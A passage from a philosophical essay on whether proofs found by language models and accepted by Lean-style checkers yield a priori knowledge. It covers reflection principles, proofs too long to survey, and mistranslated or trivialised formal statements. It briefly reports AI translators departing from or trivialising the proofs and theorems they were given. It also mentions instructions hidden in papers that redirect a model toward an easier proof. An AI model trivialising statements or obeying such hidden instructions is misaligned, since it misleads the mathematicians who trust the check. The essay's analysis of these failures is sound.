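A deeper objection is that memory preserves reasoning that somebody did, whereas nobody ever went through most of the cases in the four-colour proof. Burge's 1993 view made this objection especially hard to answer, because he held that a hearer can't know something from a source that doesn't believe it. Graham reports that Burge later allowed exceptions: sometimes a person can learn a fact through a chain in which nobody knew it, provided that the chain contains enough warrant to be a good route to the truth. A computation might qualify, because the programmers know by reasoning that if the program reports success then the configuration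 is reducible, and the machine carries out the individual steps.

It is still disputable whether an a priori warrant can include steps that nobody thinks through. People who multiply on paper often carry digits without thinking about why the rule works, and they still gain a priori knowledge of the answer, but they perform each step themselves. The case of memory shows that a person can rely on something without a premise about its reliability, but it doesn't settle the question, because memory only keeps results that someone has already obtained. To show that a computation is reasoning, Duede and Davey have to appeal to what its users understand about it.

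Christensen and Kornblith also question whether memory is purely preservative. Psychologists have found that people partly reconstruct what they remember, using their other beliefs. Christensen and Kornblith imagine Sam, who learned from a good source that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus. He has since forgotten the source and remembers the fact only because it fits with the many absurd things he believes about Vikings from a crackpot's book. They judge that his belief is no longer justified. If so, the beliefs that sustain a memory affect its warrant, and when those beliefs are empirical, the warrant is partly empirical. Some human proofs would then be partly empirical as well, which is more of a problem for a priori knowledge in general than for the comparison between people and machines.

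### What Burge withdrew

Burge changed his mind about part of this. Graham traces the change through the 2011 postscript to *Content Preservation* and other pieces in Burge's collection *Cognition Through Understanding* (2013). He withdrew three claims about human beings:

- that they can have a priori warrant for believing that someone has asserted something
- that they can have a priori warrant for believing it because someone has asserted it
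- that they can gain a priori knowledge in this way

He now describes the default warrant for believing what others say as "empirical, but barely empirical". He still holds, though, that the acceptance principle has an a priori basis in the nature of reason.

Burge gave up the claim because hearing well contributes to the reliability of understanding, even when there is no inference. Rick can understand Sally only if he hears her words correctly, so his hearing is part of what makes him good at understanding her. Burge had earlier stressed that people hear sounds, not meanings, and had inferred that hearing merely triggers understanding. Malmgren (2006) objected that someone who sees a light on in a professor's office, and concludes that the professor is in, has perceptual evidence without seeing the professor. Graham thinks this objection misses Burge's point, because the example involves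 inference from background knowledge, which Burge had always classed as empirical.

He had also imagined beings who receive assertions in their brains without using any senses. He still thinks such beings could have a priori warrant for what they are told, but people are not like that. He also no longer thinks hearing an assertion is like looking at a diagram. A student can learn a theorem from a diagram even if she is wrong about what the teacher drew, as long as she understands the proof it suggests to her. Christensen and Kornblith had made a similar point in 1997. If Ben finds out that he only hallucinated Mary telling him about a stop sign, he loses his reason to believe the sign exists.

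Burge put the withdrawal in terms of understanding other people, but the same reasoning applies to reading a computer screen. A mathematician who hallucinates the message that a proof contains no errors gains no warrant from the check. By Burge's later standard, then, anyone who relies on a printout knows the theorem empirically, but only because they have to read the result. This is a problem for Duede and Davey, whose argument builds on Burge's 1998 paper. It doesn't revive Tymoczko's argument, because the mathematician still needs no premise about the reliability of computers.

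Duede and Davey could reply that mathematicians also have to read their own notes. A mathematician who looks up a lemma she proved last year, and uses it without rechecking the proof, depends on reading her handwriting correctly. By the same standard, her knowledge of the new theorem is barely empirical too. One can accept that and keep "a priori" for proofs a person can hold in her head, or use it more loosely to cover long proofs on paper. Either way, the need for reading puts the transparent computer in no worse a position than the notebook. The remaining difference is that she once did the reasoning in the notebook herself.

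## How a check can carry warrant when the generator is opaque

Appel and Haken understood the program that worked through their cases. When a language model writes a proof, people don't understand how the model found it, and the proof may be too long for them to read. Duede and Davey's second main claim is that people can still gain a priori knowledge of the theorem if a checker they understand accepts the proof. For a formal statement *S*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

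1. A computer has stored a file that purports to be a formal proof of *S* from certain axioms.
2. The checker is mathematically transparent to its user and checks the file as a person would.
3. When a process of that kind reports a result, the user has a priori warrant to accept it, unless she has a reason for doubt.
4. The checker reports no errors, and she has no reason for doubt.
5. So she has a priori warrant to believe that *S* has a correct proof from those axioms.
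6. Whatever has a correct proof from those axioms is true.
7. So she has a priori warrant to believe *S*.

The argument takes for granted that *S* means what people think it means.

### Who wrote the file

None of the premises mentions the author of the file. Suppose a mathematician, a language model and a random typist each produced a file, and the three files match character for character. Either all three are correct proofs or none is, and a checker that reads only the file will give the same verdict on each. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) makes the same point about proofs that models write without supervision: "nobody needs to trust the model's reasoning, only the checker".

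Readers of ordinary proofs, by contrast, have to fill gaps and so rely on the author. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, even say that marks on a page signal nothing without the activity that produced them. Tanswell and Berg explain that mathematicians who check a colleague's paper assume good faith and know what kinds of mistake people tend to make. But a language model can go wrong in routine passages that no competent mathematician would get wrong, so a reader would have to be equally alert on every line, which people are bad at.

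Tanswell and Berg also imagine a model that has learned something almost like addition, in which 2 + 2 is 4 except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it is 5. No finite record of correct answers could rule out every such exception. A formal checker would reject that line, because it applies the same definition of addition everywhere. The checker's own record could not rule out a similar quirk in the checker, but someone who has read its code can see that no rule depends on line numbers. Transparency therefore gives her a better reason than a good record alone to expect correct verdicts in new cases.

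The author can still matter as evidence when the checker may be faulty. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one bad file in a trillion, and the typist produces a correct proof once in 10²⁰ attempts. In 10²⁰ attempts, the checker would accept about one correct proof and 100 million bad files. If half of a mathematician's files are correct, only about one in a trillion of the accepted ones would be bad. So a user who knows that an accepted file came from the typist should suspect that the checker made a mistake. If she then learns that a mathematician independently wrote the identical file, she no longer has that reason for doubt. The author's identity can create or remove a reason for doubt, but her ground for believing *S* is still the check.

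### Does the checker do what a person would do?

Duede and Davey imagine that a user could say, "The computer is now checking inference 15435", and add that it is confirming a correct use of modus ponens. Mathematicians rarely check proofs this way. Tanswell and Berg cite studies suggesting that mathematicians often "zoom out" to judge the overall idea, although some eye-tracking research suggests that they read line by line. Even reading line by line differs from the computer's check, because few lines in a research paper apply just one rule.

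One defence of the comparison is what philosophers call the standard view of proof, that an ordinary proof is correct only if someone could turn it into a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson quote Jeremy Avigad, a leading defender of this view, who holds that judging a proof correct is in effect judging that a formal proof exists, whatever the mathematician is thinking. If so, a mathematician who follows the ideas and a kernel that matches rules are checking the same thing by different methods.

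Weatherall and Wolfson reject the standard view. They argue that logicians designed formal systems to fit the arguments mathematicians already accepted, so the existence of a formal proof is not what makes an ordinary proof work. They also discuss an earlier critic, Yehuda Rav, who argued that a formalised proof is no longer about its subject matter, such as groups or manifolds, and only manipulates symbols.

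Duede and Davey's argument assumes only that matching rules is a legitimate way for a person to check a formal proof, so it doesn't depend on the standard view. People can check short proofs this way. But as Rav's point shows, someone who has matched every line of a proof with a rule has learned only that a string of symbols obeys the rules. To learn anything about groups, she also has to know what the symbols mean and have some reason to think that the rules lead to truths.

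Long calculations raise a different problem. Here is a complete proof in Lean:

```
example : 1000 * 1000 = 1000000 := rfl
```

Let *n*′ stand for the number after *n*. Addition then has two rules, *a* + 0 = *a* and *a* + *b*′ = (*a* + *b*)′. For example, 2 + 2 is 2 + 1′, which becomes (2 + 1)′, then (2 + 0)″, then 2″, which is 4. Multiplication is repeated addition, with the rules *a* × 0 = 0 and *a* × *b*′ = *a* × *b* + *a*. A kernel that used only these rules would make about a million replacements to check the line of code above. Meanwhile, a user could say only that the computer was checking the first inference.

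She could also describe the work in more detail, saying for example that the computer is now replacing 64,000 + 17′ with (64,000 + 17)′. Each replacement is legitimate and easy to understand, and a proof with a million inferences would be just as impossible to do by hand. So anyone who thinks Appel and Haken's program gave them a priori knowledge has no reason to object to the kernel's calculation. The real kernel takes shortcuts with large numbers and uses rules of thumb to decide which definitions to expand first. The order can greatly affect how long the calculation takes, but any series of legitimate replacements that turns both sides into the same expression shows that they are equal.

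Calculations like this make the length of a proof file a poor guide to how much the user takes on trust from the machine. Someone could read every line of Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem without following the millions of cases that Coq works through when checking it.

### A neural network with a better record

Suppose a neural network trained to judge Lean proofs has judged a hundred million with no known mistakes, while a bug has made the kernel wrongly accept three of them. By Duede and Davey's standard, the network still gives only inductive support. *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification* (2020) similarly holds that someone who runs the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers is justified in believing the result, but that this justification doesn't meet the standards of mathematical practice. Tanswell and Berg conclude from the same test that mathematical justification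 can't just be a matter of reliability.

A user who cares only about avoiding false beliefs should accept the network's verdict when it disagrees with the kernel's. This is consistent with Duede and Davey's argument, because a priori warrant can be weaker than empirical warrant.

But to know that the network had been right about those three proofs, someone would have to compare the disputed steps with the rules. The rules determine which proofs are correct, and the network's record only shows how well its verdicts agree with them. A kernel without bugs applies the rules, and someone who understands the kernel knows that it does.

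The network would still be useful. If it flagged as faulty a proof that the kernel had accepted, the user would have a reason for doubt. If it also identified the faulty step, she could check that step by hand, and she would then know from her own reasoning that the proof was wrong.

### Files and screens

A formal proof is a sequence of formulas, so whether *S* has a correct proof is a mathematical question, like whether an equation has a solution. It is an empirical fact that a disk holds a certain file or that a screen shows the words "no errors", but the answer to the mathematical question doesn't depend on either.

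For her warrant to be a priori, the user's ground for believing *S* has to be mathematical too, just as someone who uses a remembered lemma relies on the reasoning and not on the fact that she remembers it. If the user goes through the numbered argument herself and concludes that *S* is true partly because the checker reported no errors, one of her premises is an empirical fact about a screen. On Burge's account, that makes her whole warrant empirical. To avoid this, Duede and Davey have to treat the argument as a philosopher's explanation of why she is entitled to believe *S*, not as her own reasoning. Burge's later work, as Graham describes it, similarly holds that a justification, unlike an entitlement, involves reasons that are at work in the person's thinking, such as premises.

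What people say when asked why they believe something may not be why they believe it. A mathematician who uses a lemma she proved yesterday is plausibly thinking about numbers, not about her memory, while someone waiting for a kernel to finish is thinking about the kernel. If a colleague asks the person using the kernel why she believes *S*, she will probably say that Lean accepted it. Duede and Davey could reply that the mathematician, if asked about her lemma, might say "I proved it yesterday", which is also a fact about the past and not a mathematical reason.

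In *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, Malmgren (2006) argues that perceiving another person's words does more than make knowledge possible, and concludes that testimony never gives a priori knowledge. She doesn't extend this conclusion to memory. A checker's report seems closer to testimony than to memory, because the user perceives the report through her senses and it describes steps she never took. If Malmgren is right, the user probably knows *S* only empirically, however well she understands the checker.

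Malmgren also considers a doubt that is later removed. Professor X tells her a theorem he has just proved. Professor Y warns her that X is highly unreliable, but she later catches Y spreading lies about X. She can now know the theorem from X's word, but not a priori, because she needed empirical evidence to remove the doubt. Similarly, someone who hears that her kernel has a bug, and then that programmers have fixed it, could know *S* only empirically. Duede and Davey are more lenient about tests of a program, but on this stricter view a checker can give a priori knowledge only to people who have never had a reason to doubt it, which excludes mathematicians who follow the news about Lean.

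### A proof the model cannot produce

Suppose a language model reports that it has proved *S* but can't produce the proof. Duede and Davey say that people then have only inductive grounds for believing *S*. This seems right if nobody checked the proof. But suppose the model wrote the proof to a disk, a transparent checker accepted it, and someone then deleted the file to save space. The user can no longer recheck the proof, but the check still took place. Similarly, systems descended from LCF normally keep the theorem and discard the proof. The argument therefore requires that the checker could read the whole proof, but the proof doesn't need to still exist.

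In an intermediate case, the model shows the user any line she asks for but never the whole proof. If one line in 17 million is wrong, checking 17,000 lines at random gives her a one in a thousand chance of finding it. She could do better with a method from the early 1990s, when computer scientists showed how to rewrite a formal proof so that any error affects much of the text and a checker that reads only a few random places will probably detect it. As long as the model couldn't change the rewritten text once checking began, she could repeat the test until the chance of missing an error was tiny. She would then be in a similar position to someone who has run the Miller–Rabin test many times.

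### From "*S* has a proof" to *S*

Duede and Davey take one sentence to infer the truth of *S* from the existence of a correct proof. Two theorems of logic show that this step needs some support from outside the formal system, even though it looks trivial.

The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a list of axioms for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Logicians give every formula and every proof a code number, so that claims about proofs become claims about numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* distinguishes two such claims:

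- Proof(*p*, *S*) means that the number *p* codes a correct proof of *S*.
- Prov(*S*) means that there is some number *p* that codes a correct proof of *S*.

For any particular *p*, one can prove in PA that if *p* codes a proof of *S*, then *S*. If *p* codes a proof, that proof establishes *S*, and the "if … then" statement follows. If it doesn't, a calculation shows this, and the statement is true because its "if" part is false. So for a given file the step requires no new assumption. But when the file contains a proof, this method requires going through every line of it, which the user can't do. She needs the general claim "if Prov(*S*), then *S*", called a reflection principle, which covers proofs she hasn't read.

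Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that if PA is consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from its axioms, then PA can't prove its own consistency. Let *S* be "0 = 1". Since PA proves that 0 is not 1, the claim "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent in PA to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means that PA is consistent. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove this instance of the reflection principle.

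Martin Löb showed in the 1950s that the same problem arises for almost every statement. PA proves "if *B* is provable, then *B*" only when it already proves *B*. In the words of *Löb's theorem*, an introduction to the result on the website LessWrong, PA "cannot tell you that it can be trusted about P" unless it also tells you P. The theorem follows from Gödel's in a few steps:

1. Suppose PA proves "if *B* is provable in PA, then *B*".
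2. Add "not *B*" to the axioms. The larger system proves that *B* is not provable in PA.
3. But *B* is not provable in PA exactly when adding "not *B*" leads to no contradiction. So the larger system proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, which also applies to the larger system, that system must be inconsistent.
5. So "not *B*" contradicts the axioms of PA, which means that PA proves *B*.

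Both theorems also apply to Lean's much stronger logic, as long as it is consistent. A still stronger system might prove that Lean's logic is consistent, but we would then have to ask whether that system is consistent.

### Why people take the step anyway

We can support the reflection principle with the argument that worked for the toy checker: the axioms are true and the rules lead only from truths to truths, so every provable statement is true. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) points out that for a real mathematical theory this argument needs a theory of truth, which philosophers dispute. The warrant for the conclusion then depends on the warrant for that theory.

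Brauer's own argument is instead about reasons for doubt. Suppose someone has no mathematical reason to doubt the axioms. To have a mathematical reason to doubt "if *S* is provable, then *S*", she would need a plausible case in which *S* followed from the axioms but was false. In any such case, at least one axiom would also be false, and she has no mathematical reason to doubt any of them.

He also requires that she understand a description of the axioms and rules and recognise them as ones she accepts. This condition matters for Lean because the list it can give of the axioms a proof uses leaves out the rules of the type theory, such as those for defining new types. For most theorems in Mathlib, the list contains at most three axioms, and someone who recognises their names may still not know what she is accepting. She could learn the rules, or rely on the published translation between Lean's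 logic and set theory.

Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, describes how someone might come to believe that PA is consistent without proving it. She notices that she is prepared to accept whatever PA proves, and then realises that a contradiction in PA would destroy her confidence in it. She can then either trust PA less or believe that it is consistent. Horsten thinks that if she was justified in accepting the axioms, she is entitled to believe that they are consistent, and that her warrant is a priori if her justification for the axioms was. A guru's follower might reflect similarly and conclude that the guru is reliable, but would not be entitled to that belief, because the follower had no justification for trusting the guru to begin with.

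Horsten also knows mathematicians who are less confident about standard set theory. When they reflect on their reliance on it, they can't rule out that someone will find a contradiction in it. They could reasonably be just as cautious about Lean, whose assumptions are somewhat stronger. But the same caution would apply to any theorem that a person proves from those assumptions on paper.

Consistency is also weaker than the principle that everything provable is true, but it is enough to guarantee the truth of some theorems. Suppose someone proves from consistent axioms that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If this were false, a finite calculation could identify an exception, so the axioms would also prove that an exception exists and would therefore be inconsistent. The same reasoning applies to Fermat's Last Theorem and the four-colour theorem, and to the Riemann hypothesis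 by way of an equivalent statement about whole numbers.

Knowing that the axioms are consistent isn't enough to trust a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, because no finite calculation could refute that claim. Consistent axioms can have false consequences. For example, if PA is consistent, one can add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" without producing a contradiction.

A number theorist who cites a theorem from a journal accepts it because she believes a correct proof exists. Mathematicians seldom think about this inference, but someone who trusts a proof checker makes the same one, and if it were illegitimate, the number theorist would be unjustified too. Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit what people can prove within a system. PA, for example, can't prove its own reflection principle. But these limits don't make it unreasonable to trust the system.

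### Knowing that a proof exists

A person can know that a proof exists without having one. The toy logic can't prove Peirce's law, but with that law added as a third axiom pattern, it can prove every "if … then" formula that is true whatever its letters stand for. Someone who knows this result can confirm that a long formula is always true by trying every combination of true and false for its letters. She then knows that the formula has a formal proof, although nobody has written one.

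The user of a checker is in a similar position. Tanswell and Berg discuss Kenny Easwaran's idea that a proof should be transferable, meaning that an expert can become convinced of the conclusion just by considering each step. The user hasn't considered the steps. If she knows *S*, she infers it from the fact that a checker accepted a proof, and she can't say which hypotheses the proof needs or where it uses them.

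Duede and Davey could describe the check differently. A mathematician reading a proof usually follows the steps to *S*, without separately thinking "this is a correct proof of *S*, so *S* is true". Perhaps a kernel follows the steps on the user's behalf, in which case the user wouldn't need the reflection principle. This description suits LCF especially well, because its protected code constructs the theorem step by step instead of inspecting a finished proof. But although the user understands the rules the kernel applies, a language model chose which rules to apply and in what order, for reasons nobody knows. Counting the whole derivation as the user's reasoning means accepting that reasoning can be hers even though she had no part in planning it. Duede and Davey avoid that assumption by arguing from the existence of a proof, but they then need the reflection principle.

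### Where the doubts lie

If all the premises hold, the user has the same kind of warrant for *S* as Appel and Haken had for their computer's results. This warrant is a priori but fallible, and it doesn't depend on understanding the language model. Weatherall and Wolfson argue that a correct formal proof may contribute little to mathematics, but they deliberately don't focus on justification, so their view is compatible with this argument.

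The most doubtful premise is that a transparent process gives its user a priori warrant. It depends on an imperfect comparison between the checker and memory, and Burge came to think that people's warrant for believing what others report is always empirical. The premise that the checker is transparent to its user is false for most Lean users, though some could make it true by studying a small checker. If either premise fails, the user can still have strong empirical evidence for *S* from the checker's record and from agreement between independent checkers.

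Philosophers disagree less about whether the checker is sound and the axioms are true, but more depends on these two assumptions. If the user is wrong about either, *S* may be false, and a mathematician who relies on *S* may derive other false results.

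## Whether the checked statement is the intended one

Even if the checker is sound and the axioms are true, a successful check establishes only the formal statement *S*. The user usually wants to know whether a claim stated in ordinary words, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, is true, and *S* is somebody's translation of that claim. The kernel works with *S* alone, so it cannot detect a bad translation. Someone has to read *S* and judge whether it matches the intended claim.

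### False statements and trivial ones

Fermat's Last Theorem says that if *n* is at least 3, no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ. In his Xena post, Buzzard gives a two-line Lean definition that looks like this theorem. With the letters changed, it reads:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n x y z : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and ℕ is Lean's type of natural numbers, which includes 0. The statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the definition, because a statement doesn't have to be true to be defined. Adding the conditions 0 < *x* and 0 < *y* fixes the statement, since *z* then has to be positive too.

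This mistake would do little harm. If Lean is sound, nobody can prove a false statement, so anyone who tried would eventually notice the problem. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If the definition also required *n* to be a multiple of 4, the statement would be true, and Fermat's argument for *n* = 4 would prove it.

A lecture from VIASM (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a Lean theorem named "primes are odd" has the extra hypothesis that the prime equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the hypotheses contradict each other and anything follows from them. Lean therefore accepts the proof, and it does not check whether the theorem's name matches its statement.

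Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built a subtler example. One version of Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number *n* from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes, *p* + *q* = *n*. Karazoupis replaced this equation with one that looks equivalent, (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0. But in Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy the new equation for every such *n*, so the "proof" needs almost no mathematics. Karazoupis checked this pair against 999,998 even numbers, and its sum equalled *n* only for the first, 6.

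All six kernel checks that Karazoupis ran accepted the proof. Running several checkers protects users against a bug in one of them, but here each kernel worked correctly and verified a proof of the statement it was given.

### Statements too long to read

OpenAI's release of 722 papers in October 2026 contains a more basic kind of mismatch. By Buzzard's count, 290 of the results came with Lean code, and for about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and it seemed to Buzzard that it had published some of the formalisations before they were finished. For many of the other papers, nobody had yet compared the two statements carefully, although he had no reason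 to expect problems.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually make such a comparison quickly. It takes much longer when the theorem is about things that Mathlib doesn't yet define, because she also has to read the new definitions.

The formal classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom announced the same month, is an example. The theorem is that every such group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The statement takes only a few lines, but its file imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on. Tau Ceti's developers say they are not trying to curate mathematics as Mathlib's developers do. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

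A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, not counting any proof of the conjecture.

Tymoczko worried about proofs that nobody could survey, but a statement can be just as hard to survey. In one respect a statement like that is a worse problem, because a small checker can follow a proof for us but can't decide what people meant. The length of a proof is little guide to the length of its statement. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state with Mathlib's definitions, but the formal proof of November 2026, in which the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence, is 17 million lines long.

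Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence by far that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system proved it. If a mistake in the definition of one sporadic group had produced a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no sound system could have proved it. But this reasoning doesn't rule out a list that is too broad. If one definition accidentally covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be true but worthless.

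This affects what kind of knowledge people get from the check. If Duede and Davey are right, someone who understands a small checker can know Axiom's formal theorem a priori. But if she hasn't read the 5,600 lines and relies instead on a judgement about which mistakes are likely, she has only empirical grounds for thinking that the formal theorem states the classification, so what she learns about the classification from the check is also empirical.

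### A correct theorem with a wrong proof

People increasingly use AI for autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. Scientific American reported in August 2026 that the company Math, Inc. had given its system, Gauss, only a paper on the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions. Gauss turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean. The company's systems can also correct minor errors in a paper while translating it. This helps someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a successful check then doesn't show that the original paper was free of errors.

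Bastounis and colleagues wrote a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, and asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean. The theorem is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and neither factor is negative in this range. The faulty proof factorises it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². ChatGPT used the correct factors in the Lean version, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who heard only that Lean had accepted a translation of the written proof would have thought that the written proof was right.

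The usual procedure encourages the AI to depart from the original proof. The AI revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean accepts any valid proof of the statement, whether or not it resembles the original. If the original is wrong, the AI can succeed only by finding a different proof.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. Another of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether smooth solutions of these equations always exist or can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that 10,000 AI agents had found a blow-up. OpenAI published a written proof and Lean code.

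One mismatch is in an estimate in Lemma 8.6 of the paper. The lemma solves the equation *Nφ* = *F*, where *F* is a smooth function on a torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined) and *N* is a certain kind of derivative. The paper bounds *φ* and its first *m* derivatives in terms of the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses the first *m* + 5 derivatives of *F*, so its result is weaker.

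We can check the paper's stronger version by hand. Write *F* as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers *k*.

1. If the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are bounded, wave *k* has size at most a constant times 1/(1 + |*k*|)^(*m*+4).
2. Solving the equation multiplies this by at most a constant times 1 + |*k*|.
3. Taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by at most a constant times |*k*|^*m*.
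4. That leaves at most a constant times 1/(1 + |*k*|)³, and the sum of these over all pairs *k* is finite.

The Lean code uses a general lemma that leads to a fourth power in the last step instead of a third, so its estimate requires one more derivative than the written one. This weaker estimate was evidently enough for the final theorem. The written argument is fine, but Lean has not checked it, so a mathematician who needs the four-derivative version elsewhere can't cite the Lean code for it.

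The other mismatch is larger. The paper uses a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms to bound an integral involving the fluid's pressure. The Lean code uses a simpler fact about these operators and a different argument to prove a different bound. Bastounis and colleagues say that the two bounds are hard to compare.

They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, but they say it still needs ordinary refereeing. This is compatible with OpenAI's own description of the code in its *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository as formalisations of the papers' "results", which need not mean their arguments. "Mistranslation" is therefore a fair word only if someone presents the code as a check of the written proof.

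One can also ask whether OpenAI's formal theorem is the one that mathematicians wanted. It says that for some smooth starting state, and some smooth outside force acting on the fluid, no smooth solution lasts for ever. The official description of the prize problem allows such a force in two of its four alternatives. But a fluid left to itself is a harder case, because the proof can't choose a force to help. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that the proof seemed eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. So a formal statement can match the official wording exactly and still leave people arguing about whether the wording captured the question. (By November there was an AI-assisted result without a force, one of the three that Tao ranked.)

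Someone who wants to check a written argument can translate it piece by piece. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes *PISTIS*, a system that splits a written proof into segments and formalises each one, so that a gap shows up where it occurs instead of being hidden by the software's own proof. The paper tries this on Euclid's *Elements*, a good choice because Euclid's gaps are well known. In his first proof, he draws two circles and uses a point where they cross without showing that they cross, so a faithful translation would get stuck at that step.

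### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about faithful autoformalisation. The theorem is narrower than their summary of it, which is that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem".

They imagine a textbook that takes a polynomial *p* with whole-number coefficients and defines *N* as the smallest natural number *n* for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The book sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. This is trivial if *N* exists, but it may not. For instance, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* = 0 has the solution *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0 for every *n*. Lean accepts a translation of the statement even then, because Mathlib's function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty. *N* becomes 0, *r* becomes 1, and the identity holds for a number the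 textbook never defined.

According to Bastounis and colleagues, a faithful translator would have to refuse in such a case, so it would have to decide whether *N* exists. They show that no program can do this for every polynomial with nine or more unknowns. The proof relies on the work that settled Hilbert's tenth problem, which lets one write, for any computer program, an equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops on input *n*. *N* then exists exactly when the program runs for ever on some input. Deciding this for every program is harder than deciding whether a program stops on one given input, which is already impossible. They obtain questions arbitrarily high in the hierarchy of unsolvable problems by replacing *N* with more complicated definitions.

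So no translator can handle every possible text correctly without sometimes answering "I don't know". The theorem doesn't show that AI will mistranslate any particular text, or how often mistranslation happens. People have no general method for finding out whether *N* exists either, but a translator doesn't have to find out. It could write "if *N* exists, then …", which isn't quite what the textbook says but makes the unproved assumption visible to the reader. A careful referee would similarly ask the author to prove that *N* exists.

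The case against trusting AI translations rests mainly on their record. In spring 2026, researchers at Meta announced that AI had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines. Bastounis and colleagues quote reactions from Lean users. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta claimed success on 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the successes in algebraic geometry were exactly the results that Mathlib already contained. These comments come from an online discussion and cover only part of the project, but they are damning about that part. Meta had tried to check that the translations were faithful, but left most of that checking to other AI systems.

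### Do language models share our concepts?

Tanswell and Berg have a more philosophical reason for distrusting autoformalisation. They argue that no record of correct answers can show which rule a model has learned, which is also the point of their imagined model that gets 2 + 2 wrong on a single line. They borrow Saul Kripke's example of "quus", an operation that gives the same answer as "plus" until the total exceeds some enormous number, and extend the worry to definitions and rules of inference.

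A human mathematician might also have learned quus. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share similar biology and culture, and that long experience shows such misunderstandings between them are rare and easy to fix. Language models lack this background, and they already behave in strange and unpredictable ways.

They conclude that a proof from a language model can't provide properly mathematical justification, however reliable the model becomes, and that having people check the proofs doesn't fix this. They use Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which a machine does the thinking and a person watches for mistakes, a job people do badly, especially when mistakes are rare.

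Autoformalisation doesn't restore it either, they argue, because a language model does the translating. The checker may reject a valid proof because the model mistranslated it, or accept a translation in which the model made the theorem trivial or added an axiom. A dishonest author could also hide an instruction in a paper telling the model to output a formal proof of some easier result.

They are right about rejections, which show very little about the original proof. Their argument about acceptances depends on who wrote the formal statement. Suppose a mathematician writes it herself, using Mathlib's definition of addition, and a model that has learned quus then tries to prove it. The kernel uses Mathlib's definition, not the model's, so if it accepts the proof, every step is correct for plus. A hidden instruction might change the model's proof but couldn't change the statement the mathematician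 asked the checker to verify.

Tanswell and Berg quote the computer scientist Talia Ringer, who says that unreliable models do no harm if they write formal proofs of theorems "we have already stated". Their objections mostly concern a different case, in which the model translates the theorem as well as the proof. They nearly grant this in a footnote, where they say that the danger depends on whether the system checks a proof alone or a proof together with its theorem, but add that a model could still trivialise both.

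Their argument is much stronger against long statements written by AI. Someone who reads Tau Ceti's 5,600 lines of definitions is a reverse centaur. Nearly every line will be fine, but she has to stay alert for one that isn't, and checking the proof again with any kernel won't help her find it.

### Getting the statement right

The simplest precaution is to keep statements short and build them from definitions that many people have read and used. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalisation follows this policy. Its organisers want problems whose statements mostly use existing Mathlib definitions, plus perhaps a page of extra material, and they review each problem before adding it.

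It also helps to settle the statement before the AI starts work. With comparator, the strict tool that the Lean Language Reference recommends for unreviewed AI proofs, the user supplies a statement she trusts, and the tool tests whether the AI's file proves exactly that statement. The AI then can't replace the theorem with an easier one unnoticed. But comparator can't check whether the user was right to trust the statement, and Karazoupis's false Goldbach passed its test.

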